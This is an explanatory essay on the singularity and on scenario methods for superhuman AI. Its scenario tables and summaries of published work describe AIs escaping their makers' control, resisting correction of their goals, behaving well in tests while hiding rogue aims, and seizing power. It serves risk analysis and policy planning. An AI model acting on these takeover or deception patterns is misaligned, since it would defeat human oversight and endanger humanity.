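# Beneficial and Rogue Superhuman AI: Scenario Analysis of the Singularity as Threat and Opportunity

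## What the singularity is, and what a scenario is

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which artificial intelligence (AI) that improves itself drives change faster than humans can predict or control. The name comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite and the usual equations no longer apply. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) credits the modern use of the term to a 1983 opinion article by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Earlier, in 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity" in human history.

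The proposed cause of the singularity is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which better AI builds still better AI. Some writers, including Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), use both terms for the same chain of events. Distinguishing them is useful because the loop could start and then level off while humans could still follow events, resulting in a small intelligence explosion without a singularity.

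### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave a short argument for the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument, with one gap filled in, is as follows.

1. Suppose there is a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good's name for it was an "ultraintelligent machine".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
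3. So this machine can design better machines than any human can. Since humans designed it, that includes machines better than itself. (Chalmers supplies this last bit of reasoning.)
4. The better machine is in the same position as its maker and can repeat the step. So can its successor, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers ends his quotation of the passage just before this condition. The condition is important but odd, because it lets humans rely on the machine to explain how to control it, yet they could trust the explanation only if the machine was already docile when they asked. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the condition but doesn't believe it. He thinks such a machine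 would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The argument assumes that the machine already exists. Good had sketched a way to build it three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A larger budget would then produce one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and a little more money would produce one with that of a baby Newton. Its owners would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it for a better design.

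The most important step in Good's argument is the repetition. Chalmers calls the assumption behind it a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, though Chalmers grants that it may not make sense to multiply intelligence. Chalmers also gives an example of how the thesis could fail, in which returns diminish and a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21%, however long the series runs. Machines design better machines in both cases. Good's reasoning alone can't settle which case is nearer the truth, but measurements of recent AI progress bear on the question.

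The reasoning also doesn't establish how fast this would happen. To argue that it would be fast, people usually add a second idea, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. If computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the newest chips, then the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but a great deal could still change in a short time.

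Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine able to design its successor might not want to replace itself. His answer was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers handles the point more generally by adding "absent defeaters" to each premise, where a defeater is a disaster, a lack of inclination or someone's active prevention. So machines end up far more intelligent than humans if nobody and nothing stops the cycle of improvement and its returns don't diminish too much.

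### Writing about what cannot be predicted

Vinge's 1993 paper added the claim the singularity is known for, that we cannot foresee what comes after it. Animals adapt at about the pace of natural selection, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He argued that machines running such experiments much faster still would leave humans behind as humans left the animals behind, and that their arrival is therefore "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought that science-fiction writers had felt this first, since their job was to extrapolate and their extrapolations kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he said that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

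If that is literally true, scenarios of superhuman AI seem like a waste of time. We would understand such an AI no better than a flatworm understands *Tosca*, so we would have no reason to prefer one scenario to another.

Vinge himself did not write as though the world after the singularity were completely unpredictable. His 1993 paper describes human extinction, human-like minds kept on as components of larger ones, and a golden age with something close to immortality. He also tells readers that they have the freedom to "establish initial conditions" that make a bad result less likely. That advice is useful only to someone with at least a rough idea of which conditions lead to which outcomes. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of replies, argued that anyone who believed nothing could be known about the world after the singularity would have no reason to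 try to make the singularity go well. In the same collection, the writer Damien Broderick quotes Anders Sandberg's complaint that "we cannot predict anything" tends to end discussions much as "the Will of God" does.

A better reading of Vinge is that the singularity makes only some things unpredictable. Someone playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would be just as good at chess. But they can predict the result with near certainty, because they know the grandmaster's goal and skill. Much of what is worth putting in a scenario can be predicted in the same way.

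The actors in the approach to the singularity are companies, governments and researchers with ordinary human motives. Vinge reasons about them in the ordinary way when he argues that laws against advanced AI would only ensure that somebody else built it first.

We can also reason, at least in part, about an AI's goals. The 1998 contributor argued that a superhuman AI would be very good at making the world fit its values and that those values would come from its makers, so a forecaster should study what the makers are likely to value. This argument holds only if the makers pass on their values without serious mistakes and the AI then keeps them. The contributor was fairly relaxed about both conditions, but many people are not. Even someone who rejects the contributor's answer can still ask what would follow if an AI had a particular goal.

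One can also ask who holds power, that is, whether there is one such machine or several, and whether any human or institution can still give it orders. The same contributor expected economic reasoning to predict some of what competing AIs do.

Most of what cannot be predicted about the singularity is detail. Nobody can say now which inventions a superhuman AI would make or how it would win a conflict, and still less what life would be like for minds that can copy and merge themselves. A particular weapon or cure that a scenario describes from after the singularity is best read as a placeholder for "something that works". Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a different kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run fast for the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight. He also observed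 that most speculation assumes the weak kind. That warning probably still applies to scenarios, whose AIs often reason like quick and tireless people.

### Superhuman, rogue and benevolent

A superhuman AI, which many writers call a superintelligence, outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This definition concerns only performance. Chalmers also measures intelligence by what a system does, so a machine with no inner experience could qualify, and could transform the world as much as a conscious one.

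Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals that its makers or humanity intend. Good described the idea, without using the word, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He expected an "explosion" once machines could design better machines, thought it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Giving a machine the intended aim is difficult. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in his endorsement of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, describes the danger as machines that do "what we ask but not what we really intend". The goals of an AI's makers can also differ from those of humanity. A dictator's AI that shares the dictator's goals is aligned with its maker but badly misaligned with nearly everyone else.

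A rogue AI both pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists correction. A program that has a mistaken goal but lets its makers fix it is misaligned without being rogue. An AI that helps its owner commit a crime the owner planned is being misused.

The definition does not require malice. The 1998 contributor imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. Such a machine would have reason to use humans and everything they live on as material. It would also have reason to resist correction, since changing its goal would mean fewer benches. The contributor saw nothing incoherent in this but found it hard to see why anyone would build such a machine on purpose. Someone could still build one by accident.

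A benevolent AI is a superhuman AI whose own goals lead it to act for the good of humans and other beings that matter morally. An obedient AI instead follows its owner's orders. Vinge describes the obedient ideal, which he associates with Isaac Asimov's robot stories, as a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities that grants every safe wish. Without the limit to safe wishes, such a machine would be as good or as bad as whoever gives the orders. A benevolent machine would sometimes refuse an order if it followed the maxim Vinge offers for this ideal: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge remembered the maxim as Good's but could no longer find the source.

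This causes trouble in practice, because a refusal looks much the same to the operator whatever the reason for it. An AI can even meet both definitions. A government might build an AI to fight a war, then find that it cares about the people on the other side and resists all attempts to retrain it. That AI would be rogue, because its makers did not intend its goals and cannot correct it, but it may well be benevolent too, because it acts for the good of humans.

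### Existential catastrophe and existential hope

People who discuss the worst outcomes of superhuman AI usually speak of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, explain why a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, watches everyone and makes escape impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano kills the remaining humans. Under the narrow definition, only the eruption counts as the catastrophe, even though the regime had already done the worst of the damage.

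The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development, correctly counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then consider a version in which humanity has a slight chance of escape. The takeover still seems to be a catastrophe, but if humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent, and Bostrom's definition gives no clear answer. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The expected value of the future is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.

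Suppose, for illustration, that a flourishing future is worth 100 and any other future 0. Before the regime, humanity has an 80% chance of flourishing. Under the regime, it has a 10% chance of escaping, which would restore its 80% chance of flourishing.

| Situation | Chance of a flourishing future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the regime | 80% | 80 |
| Regime in power, escape possible | 10% of 80%, or 8% | 8 |
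| Escape no longer possible | 0% | 0 |
| Escape succeeds | 80% | 80 |

The takeover destroys nine-tenths of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even though everyone is still alive and hope remains. If the regime then makes escape impossible, expected value falls from 8 to 0, which is a second catastrophe. If humanity escapes, expected value rises tenfold. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, from J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and suggest the origin of life as a real example. Existential hope is the chance of a eucatastrophe, which is 10% here.

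A rogue AI could replace the regime in the table, and the numbers would stay the same. A benevolent AI that removed most other dangers to humanity would belong in the last row.

Applying the definition takes judgment. "Value" stands for whatever we care about, so people who care about different things will disagree over which events are catastrophes. The probabilities are meant to be objective, but nobody can look them up. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* also discusses how useful the positive concept is likely to be in practice. It is useful here mainly because it puts gains and losses on one scale, whereas counting only the catastrophes averted leaves out the benefits that a delay or a ban might forfeit.

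### Scenarios, forecasts and prescriptive scenarios

A forecast is a claim about how probable an event is or when it will happen. In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good had made a bolder forecast in 1962, when he guessed 1978. Forecasts are useful because events can prove them wrong. Good's was wrong, and Vinge's runs through the end of 2030.

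A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of one way the future could go, with no claim that it will. Vinge's 2007 talk is a clear example because it describes futures he did not expect. In one, the "Age of Failed Dreams", nobody works out how to write software that makes proper use of powerful hardware. Large automation projects fail so badly that their backers abandon them. Demand for better chips then falls, manufacturers slow down, and progress stalls even though no physical limit prevents it. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking what happened to the singularity. Vinge says in the talk that he still considers the singularity the most likely outcome, barring catastrophe. He described the other futures because, if he was wrong, plans for the next several centuries would matter a great deal.

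The same events can be a forecast or a scenario, depending on what the writer claims. Vinge forecast the singularity in his 1993 paper, but in his *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005) he presented it as "Scenario 3", alongside another in which hardware stops improving and programmers have time to do things right.

A prescriptive scenario shows a recommended course of action being carried out, with its consequences. Good's 1962 essay contains a very short one. He thought there should eventually be only one superhuman machine, under the control of the United Nations, since rival machines might come into conflict. He then described how this might come about: America and Russia build the first two machines, which hold a summit conference by satellite and decide to connect themselves into one. Good was at least half joking, but his sketch has a gap. He doesn't explain why machines built by hostile governments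 would agree to merge, and says only that they will "presumably" do so. Readers can test a prescriptive scenario by asking whether each step would really follow if people took the advice, but they can't refute it by pointing out that it didn't happen.

Those who write about superhuman AI take four broad views of how it would turn out. Some see it as a threat by default, because building it before anyone has solved alignment would probably lead to a rogue AI and an existential catastrophe. Others see mainly an opportunity, since a benevolent AI could end disease and poverty and help humanity through dangers it may not survive alone. A third group thinks the outcome depends on the choices people make as superhuman AI approaches, and the scenarios AI 2027 and AI 2040 dramatise this view. A fourth group expects neither extreme. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), for example, argues in *Against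 the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of a singularity rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

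## How to build a set of scenarios

Anyone who holds one of these four views can write a single scenario that supports it, because the writer decides what the scenario includes. Planners guard against this by building several scenarios from the same list of variables and choosing ones that differ in ways that matter to a decision.

Scenario planning comes from the military and business. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, wrote scenarios of how a nuclear war might start and what might follow, because nobody had experienced one. Pierre Wack led similar work at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. His team described futures in which oil-exporting countries raised prices steeply, so Shell's managers had already thought about such a shock when prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Chatham House's *Putting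 the fizz into transformative futures* traces much of today's practice to large institutions trying to survive the shocks of the 1970s and 1980s. It warns that looking only for large, obvious trends tends to reinforce mainstream views. This is a drawback when planning for superhuman AI, because its arrival would probably break many existing trends.

The method goes roughly as follows.

1. Fix the decision that the scenarios should inform, including who has to make it and when.
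2. List the uncertain variables that could change which option is best.
3. Give each variable two or more possible values and write down every combination.
4. Strike out the combinations that contradict themselves.
5. Write each remaining combination as a story in which people and AIs act for reasons.
6. Name early signs of each story, meaning events that are more likely if the world is heading towards it than if it is heading elsewhere.
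7. Test every option against all the stories.

Writing the story often exposes a problem that was hard to see in the list of combinations, because the writer has to explain who does what next and why. The UK government's guide, *The Futures Toolkit*, also includes backcasting, in which planners start from a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. Backcasting is a natural way to write a prescriptive scenario.

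### Eight futures from three variables

Suppose a government has several leading AI companies in its country and money for only one new programme. It could set up a public team with the skill and legal powers to test advanced AI systems inside the companies that build them, or it could retrain workers whose jobs AI takes over. Officials have to choose this year, without knowing what kind of superhuman AI will arrive.

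Three variables could change which programme is better. The AI's goals may be benevolent or rogue. There may be one dominant system that no other system or institution can overrule, or many systems with comparable power. The change from roughly human-level AI to superhuman AI may be abrupt, taking less time than a parliament needs to pass a law, or gradual, taking many years. Two values for each variable give eight combinations.

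| Name | Goals | Systems | Change | What happens | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Benevolent | One | Abrupt | One company's AI leaves all others behind within months, blocks dangerous projects and cures diseases | AI does most of one company's research, and its rivals can't match the results |
| Trusted Servant | Benevolent | One | Gradual | Governments hand one system more work each year, and it does the work well | Rivals stop training their own models and rent the leader's |
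| Sudden Partners | Benevolent | Many | Abrupt | Several companies' AIs become superhuman within weeks of each other and cooperate | Rivals reproduce each other's advances within days |
| Slow Commonwealth | Benevolent | Many | Gradual | AIs of similar strength spread through the economy and keep each other in check | Several companies stay level for years, and safety tests keep predicting how AIs behave after release |
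| Coup | Rogue | One | Abrupt | An AI escapes its makers' control and takes power before anyone can organise a response | AIs try to get around controls during tests while one company's lead grows quickly |
| Slow Capture | Rogue | One | Gradual | One system makes itself indispensable, and by the time its goals become plain nobody can manage without it | Officials stop overruling the AI and dismiss the staff who could replace it |
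| Scramble | Rogue | Many | Abrupt | Several rogue AIs appear almost together and fight or bargain over resources | Competing companies release equally powerful AIs that fail the same safety tests |
| Drift | Rogue | Many | Gradual | Thousands of AIs with slightly wrong goals run more and more of the economy and resist changes to those goals | AI-run firms trade mainly with each other, and regulators can't follow what they do |

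Where there are many systems, the "Goals" column describes the most powerful ones, although a real world could easily contain both kinds. The table also leaves out obedient AIs and futures in which superhuman AI never arrives. A planner who took that last possibility seriously could add "stalls" as a third value for the pace of change. This would produce 12 combinations, but the four in which progress stalls would count as one scenario because they contain no superhuman AI to have goals or to dominate, so the total would be nine.

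Sudden Partners is a doubtful cell for two reasons. First, abrupt change tends to produce one dominant system. If an AI can go from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks, a company with a two-month lead will finish before its rivals begin. Second, the cell requires every leading company to get alignment right at about the same time. If five companies each had an independent 70% chance of success, all five would succeed only 17% of the time. The scenario is still possible, because the companies might be only days apart, or might all use the same alignment method and so tend to succeed or fail together. The cell should stay in the table if its story gives a reason of this kind.

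Drift raises a different doubt because it might not last. In one ending of *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, many AIs with conflicting goals secretly control the world's infrastructure. Each avoids open conflict for fear of mutual destruction. After months of negotiation, they agree to build a single successor whose goals are a weighted compromise among their own, and it replaces them all. This story supplies a motive for merging, which was missing from Good's sketch of the American and Russian machines. But the merger depends on the AIs solving alignment for their successor, which takes them six weeks in the story after humans have struggled with it for years. If they couldn't solve it, each AI would have good reason to distrust the successor, and the stand-off might continue. Drift could therefore last or lead to Slow Capture,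 and a careful planner would write both versions.

Outsiders can often see how many strong AIs there are and how fast they are improving, but early signs of the AIs' goals are harder to find. In the Centre's Take-off scenario, a few researchers at the leading company become uneasy because their systems behave too well. They suspect the AIs have learned what evaluators want to see.

Good behaviour in a test is a sign of benevolence only if a rogue AI would be less likely to show it. Suppose officials initially think an AI is equally likely to be benevolent or rogue. If 95% of benevolent AIs and 90% of rogue ones would pass a test, a pass raises the probability that the AI is benevolent from 50% to only 51%. If 95% of benevolent AIs but only 20% of rogue ones would pass a better test, a pass would raise it to 83%.

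This is a reason to favour the testing team, whose job would include designing better tests. In Drift and Slow Capture, the team could find wrong goals while people could still do without the system. In Coup and Scramble, it would have to find them before the abrupt change began, so it would already need to be working inside the companies. In Trusted Servant and Slow Commonwealth, hospitals and ministries could use good tests to learn which AIs they could rely on, and people would get the benefits sooner. The team would add little in Guardian and Sudden Partners, where things turn out well too quickly for it to matter. It therefore helps in six of the eight cells, though in Coup and Scramble only if the government acts early.

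Retraining clearly helps in only two cells, Trusted Servant and Slow Commonwealth. When change is abrupt, workers have no time to finish a course. In the Centre's Take-off scenario, governments launch retraining programmes, then realise AI may take over the new jobs within a year. When the AI is rogue, unemployment isn't the main problem.

The eight cells needn't be equally probable, so this doesn't prove that the government should choose the testing team. A government that gave Slow Commonwealth a probability of 80% might reasonably prefer retraining, but its officials could then see that their choice depended on that one estimate.

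### From eight combinations to fifteen million

Real exercises use more variables. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the full set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre has also published an account of how its team built them using morphological analysis, the method in the steps above.

The team began with 25 variables and kept nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. It set aside mass unemployment, for example, because that would largely follow from what AI agents could do. It then turned each remaining variable into a yes-or-no condition with a threshold. One condition is that AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. Another is that somebody knows a method that reliably gives AIs their developer's goals, even when humans can no longer judge the AIs' work.

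Nine such conditions give 512 combinations. The team looked for pairs and triples of values it could rule out instead of reading through every combination. Ruling out a single pair removes 128 combinations.

That is efficient, but a mistake about one pair also removes 128 combinations. The team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, since it thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains that such research would bring. This is debatable, because governments can race towards a capability that they merely expect, and the expectation may be wrong. The team also removed some futures that it considered possible. It left out those in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, do not lead to large-scale misuse. It did not consider these futures unlikely, but it thought misuse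 was more relevant to policy. A future's absence from the final set therefore doesn't show that it can't happen.

The team grouped the surviving combinations into ten storylines and consulted 20 experts from outside the AI industry. The first drafts assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some of these experts thought a long stand-off was more plausible, so the published arms-race scenario has an ending for each. The other four scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy and Take-off, also have two endings.

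The Centre introduces its scenarios with two main variables, whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it. These resemble two of the variables in the eight-cell table. The AI's goals enter much later. Both versions of Take-off share the same history until early 2030, when AIs already run whole organisations. In one ending, "The cognitive revolution", most of them go on acting broadly for human welfare, while in the other, "Loss of control", they turn out to have been waiting for their chance. The AIs' goals already differed between the two versions by then, though nobody could tell, so no event or decision in 2030 causes the split. This branch point is uncomfortable for policymakers because the choices that could have affected it come years earlier in the story.

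The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, takes a similar approach. To build the original set in 2023, the office combined five uncertainties, each with two extremes, into 32 possible scenarios. It cut the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty and replaces the two extremes with a five-point scale. In its most dramatic scenario, also called Take-Off, AIs that acquired hidden goals during training now control critical systems.

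The office leaves new British policies out of its scenarios so that officials can add a policy and work out what it would change. It also stresses that the real future may contain elements of several scenarios or move from one to another. Like the Centre, it doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

A survey can supply such estimates, though they need to be interpreted with care. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used 14 variables with three or four values each, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. They asked people working on AI, risk and policy to rate each value for likelihood and for impact on security and stability. They received 79 sets of likelihood ratings but only 42 sets of impact ratings, because respondents found impact harder to judge. An abrupt take-off got the highest impact rating, 88 out of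 100, but a likelihood rating of only 45.

Nobody could evaluate fifteen million futures one by one, so Kilian and colleagues worked with pairs of values. They averaged the ratings within each pair, then used a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar scores. The result was four futures:

- Balancing Act has weak AI, inward-looking countries and slow progress.
- Accelerating Change has technology companies gaining power faster than institutions can adapt.
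- Shadow Intelligent Networks has general abilities emerging from many connected AIs, none of them very capable alone.
- Emergence has an abrupt take-off inside a secretive national project, with AIs that seek power. It comes closest to Coup in the eight-cell table.

The ratings somewhat support the doubt about Sudden Partners, since abrupt change tended to go with centralised control in the respondents' answers. But the combined likelihoods are averages, not probabilities. Respondents gave human-level general AI a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive take-off 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. The probability of both happening can't be higher than 0.51, the probability of the less likely one, and would be about 0.28 if the two were independent.

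Grouping by score also places emergence in a non-Western country, although respondents thought the United States or Europe was much more likely to develop advanced AI first. Values with similar scores don't necessarily belong in the same story. The method can still produce combinations that a small group of experts would never have proposed, but somebody then has to check that each one makes sense.

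### Working backwards from a catastrophe

A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to everything that could produce it, whereas scenario writers usually start from the present and see where events lead. Engineers use fault trees to study accidents at nuclear power stations. An AND gate means that all the conditions below it must hold for the event above it to happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

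Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree of the conditions under which an AI improves itself until it is superhuman, seizes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe. At the top of the tree, the catastrophe requires the AI to gain a decisive advantage over humanity and to use it unsafely. Each of these two requirements depends on three more conditions.

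| For the AI to gain a decisive advantage | For it to act unsafely |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI through self-improvement is possible | Human attempts to give it safe goals fail |
| Humans build an AI that can start the process | It doesn't make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters it |

AND gates join all six conditions, so preventing any one of them would prevent this catastrophe, but some of them can come about in many ways. For example, an attempt to give the AI safe goals fails if the theory behind it is wrong, somebody makes a coding error or an adversary interferes. It can fail before or during the AI's self-improvement, and a project may not make the attempt at all.

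It is easy to confuse "and" and "or" gates when building a tree. Containment could work by limiting the AI's self-improvement or by restraining it once it is superhuman. Either would be enough, so containment fails only if both fail, which requires an "and" gate. Barrett and Baum first write that one "or" the other must fail, then correctly explain in the next sentence that the AI must take off "and" escape restraint.

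Elsewhere, nobody knows which gate is right, and Barrett and Baum mark the gate "AND/OR?". One such gate joins the failure of safety measures built in before launch to the failure of measures taken while the AI improves itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each set of measures has an independent 30% chance of failing. If either set is enough to make the AI's goals safe, both must fail for the goals to be unsafe, which has a 9% chance. If the AI needs both sets, one failure is enough, and the chance rises to 51%. Barrett and Baum conclude that research into which combinations of measures an AI needs would be valuable, and on these numbers they seem right.

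They also attach each possible intervention to the parts of the tree it would affect. Review boards could stop a risky project before anyone builds the AI. Enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with a gradual take-off but would be of little use in an abrupt one, so its value depends on take-off speed, as the value of retraining does in the eight-cell example.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities. They assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to an AI is not a catastrophe in itself, so Guardian would not count as one. They note that replacing "unsafe" with "safe" near the top would turn the diagram into a tree for good outcomes and leave much of the rest unchanged. The tree covers only this kind of AI takeover, so a war fought with obedient AIs would need a separate tree.

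### Chains of premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigns probabilities to an argument of this kind. He considers AIs that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, and that can plan and understand how power would serve their plans. His argument about the danger from these AIs before 2070 has six premises, and he gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true.

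| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AIs | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
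| This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. Each probability in the calculation assumes that the earlier premises are true. Whatever makes one premise true often makes the next more likely, so someone who forgets this condition will multiply numbers that are too small. For instance, the 40% for the fifth premise is the chance that humanity loses its power in a world where AIs are already doing great damage, which must be far higher than the chance today.

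Small changes in the probabilities can also have a large combined effect. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would make the product about 12%, while lowering each by ten points would make it about 2%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The chain is most useful for locating a disagreement, since two people who arrive at 2% and 12% can see which premises they disagree about.

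The same multiplication lowers the probability of any single detailed scenario. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones do. Each step looks likely when checked separately, but the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Adding detail lowers that chance further, even though vivid detail can make a story feel more believable.

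The outcome of a story can be much more likely than the story itself, because other routes may lead to it. Suppose five independent routes lead to the same outcome and each has a probability of only 5%. Each route fails 95% of the time, so all five fail about 77% of the time, and the outcome has a probability of about 23%. Ruling out one route would reduce this only to about 19%.

The independence assumption needs checking here as well. If the five routes could only happen together, the outcome's probability would be 5%, and if no two of them could happen together, it would be 25%. Routes to an AI catastrophe probably overlap substantially, because many of them depend on alignment being difficult. The same arithmetic applies to good outcomes. An AI is unlikely to cure Alzheimer's disease by one particular method, but much more likely to cure it by some method.

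Carlsmith's premises describe broad classes of events, which is why his 5% estimate isn't far lower. The fifth premise, for example, is true whether the AIs take power by hacking, by persuasion or through years of growing human dependence on them.

### What an AI could do and what it would do

Even a scenario with a reasonable number of steps can leave out the most important one. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares two common arguments: that we shouldn't build a powerful enough AI because it could wipe out humanity, and that we should because it could develop medicines that save millions of lives. Both need the further premise that the AI would choose to do these things. People who make these arguments tend not to notice the missing premise, because they fill it in from their own hopes or fears.

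Barrett and Baum's tree separates whether an AI could take control, on its left side, from whether it would then do harm, on its right. The eight-cell table does something similar by giving goals their own column. But writing "benevolent" in a column is not evidence that an AI would be benevolent, and even a fixed goal doesn't determine everything an AI does. The rogue AI in Coup could kill the engineers who run its power stations, but if it had no robots to replace them yet, it would have more reason to keep them at work and perhaps to treat them well. The successor AI in the Centre's "Loss of control" ending could take the whole Earth, but it leaves humans an area the size of North America. The scenario at least explains this by saying that a few of the AIs that shaped the successor's goals cared about people, though one can doubt that explanation.

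The warning also applies to the humans in a scenario. A government could halt a dangerous project, and two rival countries could agree to slow down together, but a writer can make them do these things because the plot requires it, whether or not real governments would.

### Role-play

Role-play exercises deal with this problem by giving each character to a different person. In Intelligence Rising, the best-known role-play game about AI, players act as the leaders of states and AI companies. Each player tries to pursue their character's interests, so the organisers can't simply make everyone cooperate when the story needs it. AI 2027 also used its own role-play exercises to develop its story.

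*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports what the organisers of Intelligence Rising learned from 43 games over four years. Races between companies and countries tended to make the game world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Computer security mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could completely change the course of a game. Players' knowledge of AI risk also grew over the years, so discussion moved on to the harder problems of racing and coordination.

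These findings are about how people react to advances in AI. They are weak evidence about the advances themselves, which depend on the rules of the game, and about superhuman AI, because a human player can't act with more than human intelligence. In a chapter comparing ways of exploring AI's future, Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argues more generally that no method can reliably predict that future, so researchers should spread their attention more evenly among the methods.

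Most players in the games came from the United States and Europe, and many were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Confident players weren't clearly more accurate, and even Americans found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties. So the games are probably least reliable about how the Chinese government would behave in a race, which is one of the things planners most want to know.

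## The case that superhuman AI would be a threat by default

People who hold this view generally expect a company with ordinary intentions to build an AI it didn't want, not to build a malicious one on purpose. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about this for many years. In Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he says that if anyone builds an AI that is better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everybody on the planet dies. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky make the full case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

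The argument has five premises.

1. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give an AI reasons to gain resources, keep itself running and stop people from changing its goals.
3. Training selects for behaviour. It doesn't write the intended goal into the system.
4. An AI far abler than humans would win a conflict with them.
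5. The first failure with such an AI may be irreversible.

If all five are true, a superhuman AI built with present methods would probably have goals nobody intended and both the reasons and the ability to take power, and its makers wouldn't get a second try. "By default" means this happens unless people take unusual steps to prevent it.

### Any goal can go with any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and final goals as independent, like the two axes of a graph. Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He thinks nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, so a superhuman mind could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

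The premise rests on the idea that a good method of finding plans works for any goal. A chess program looks for moves that lead to a high score. If its programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same program will search just as skilfully for ways to lose. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, beginning with the claim that superhuman agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as mathematical idealisations and as physical machines.

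Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis is about what is possible, and doesn't imply that giving an AI a particular goal would be easy. So the first premise only removes one reason for assuming that a superhuman AI would be safe, and can't show that it would be dangerous.

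### Power is useful for almost anything

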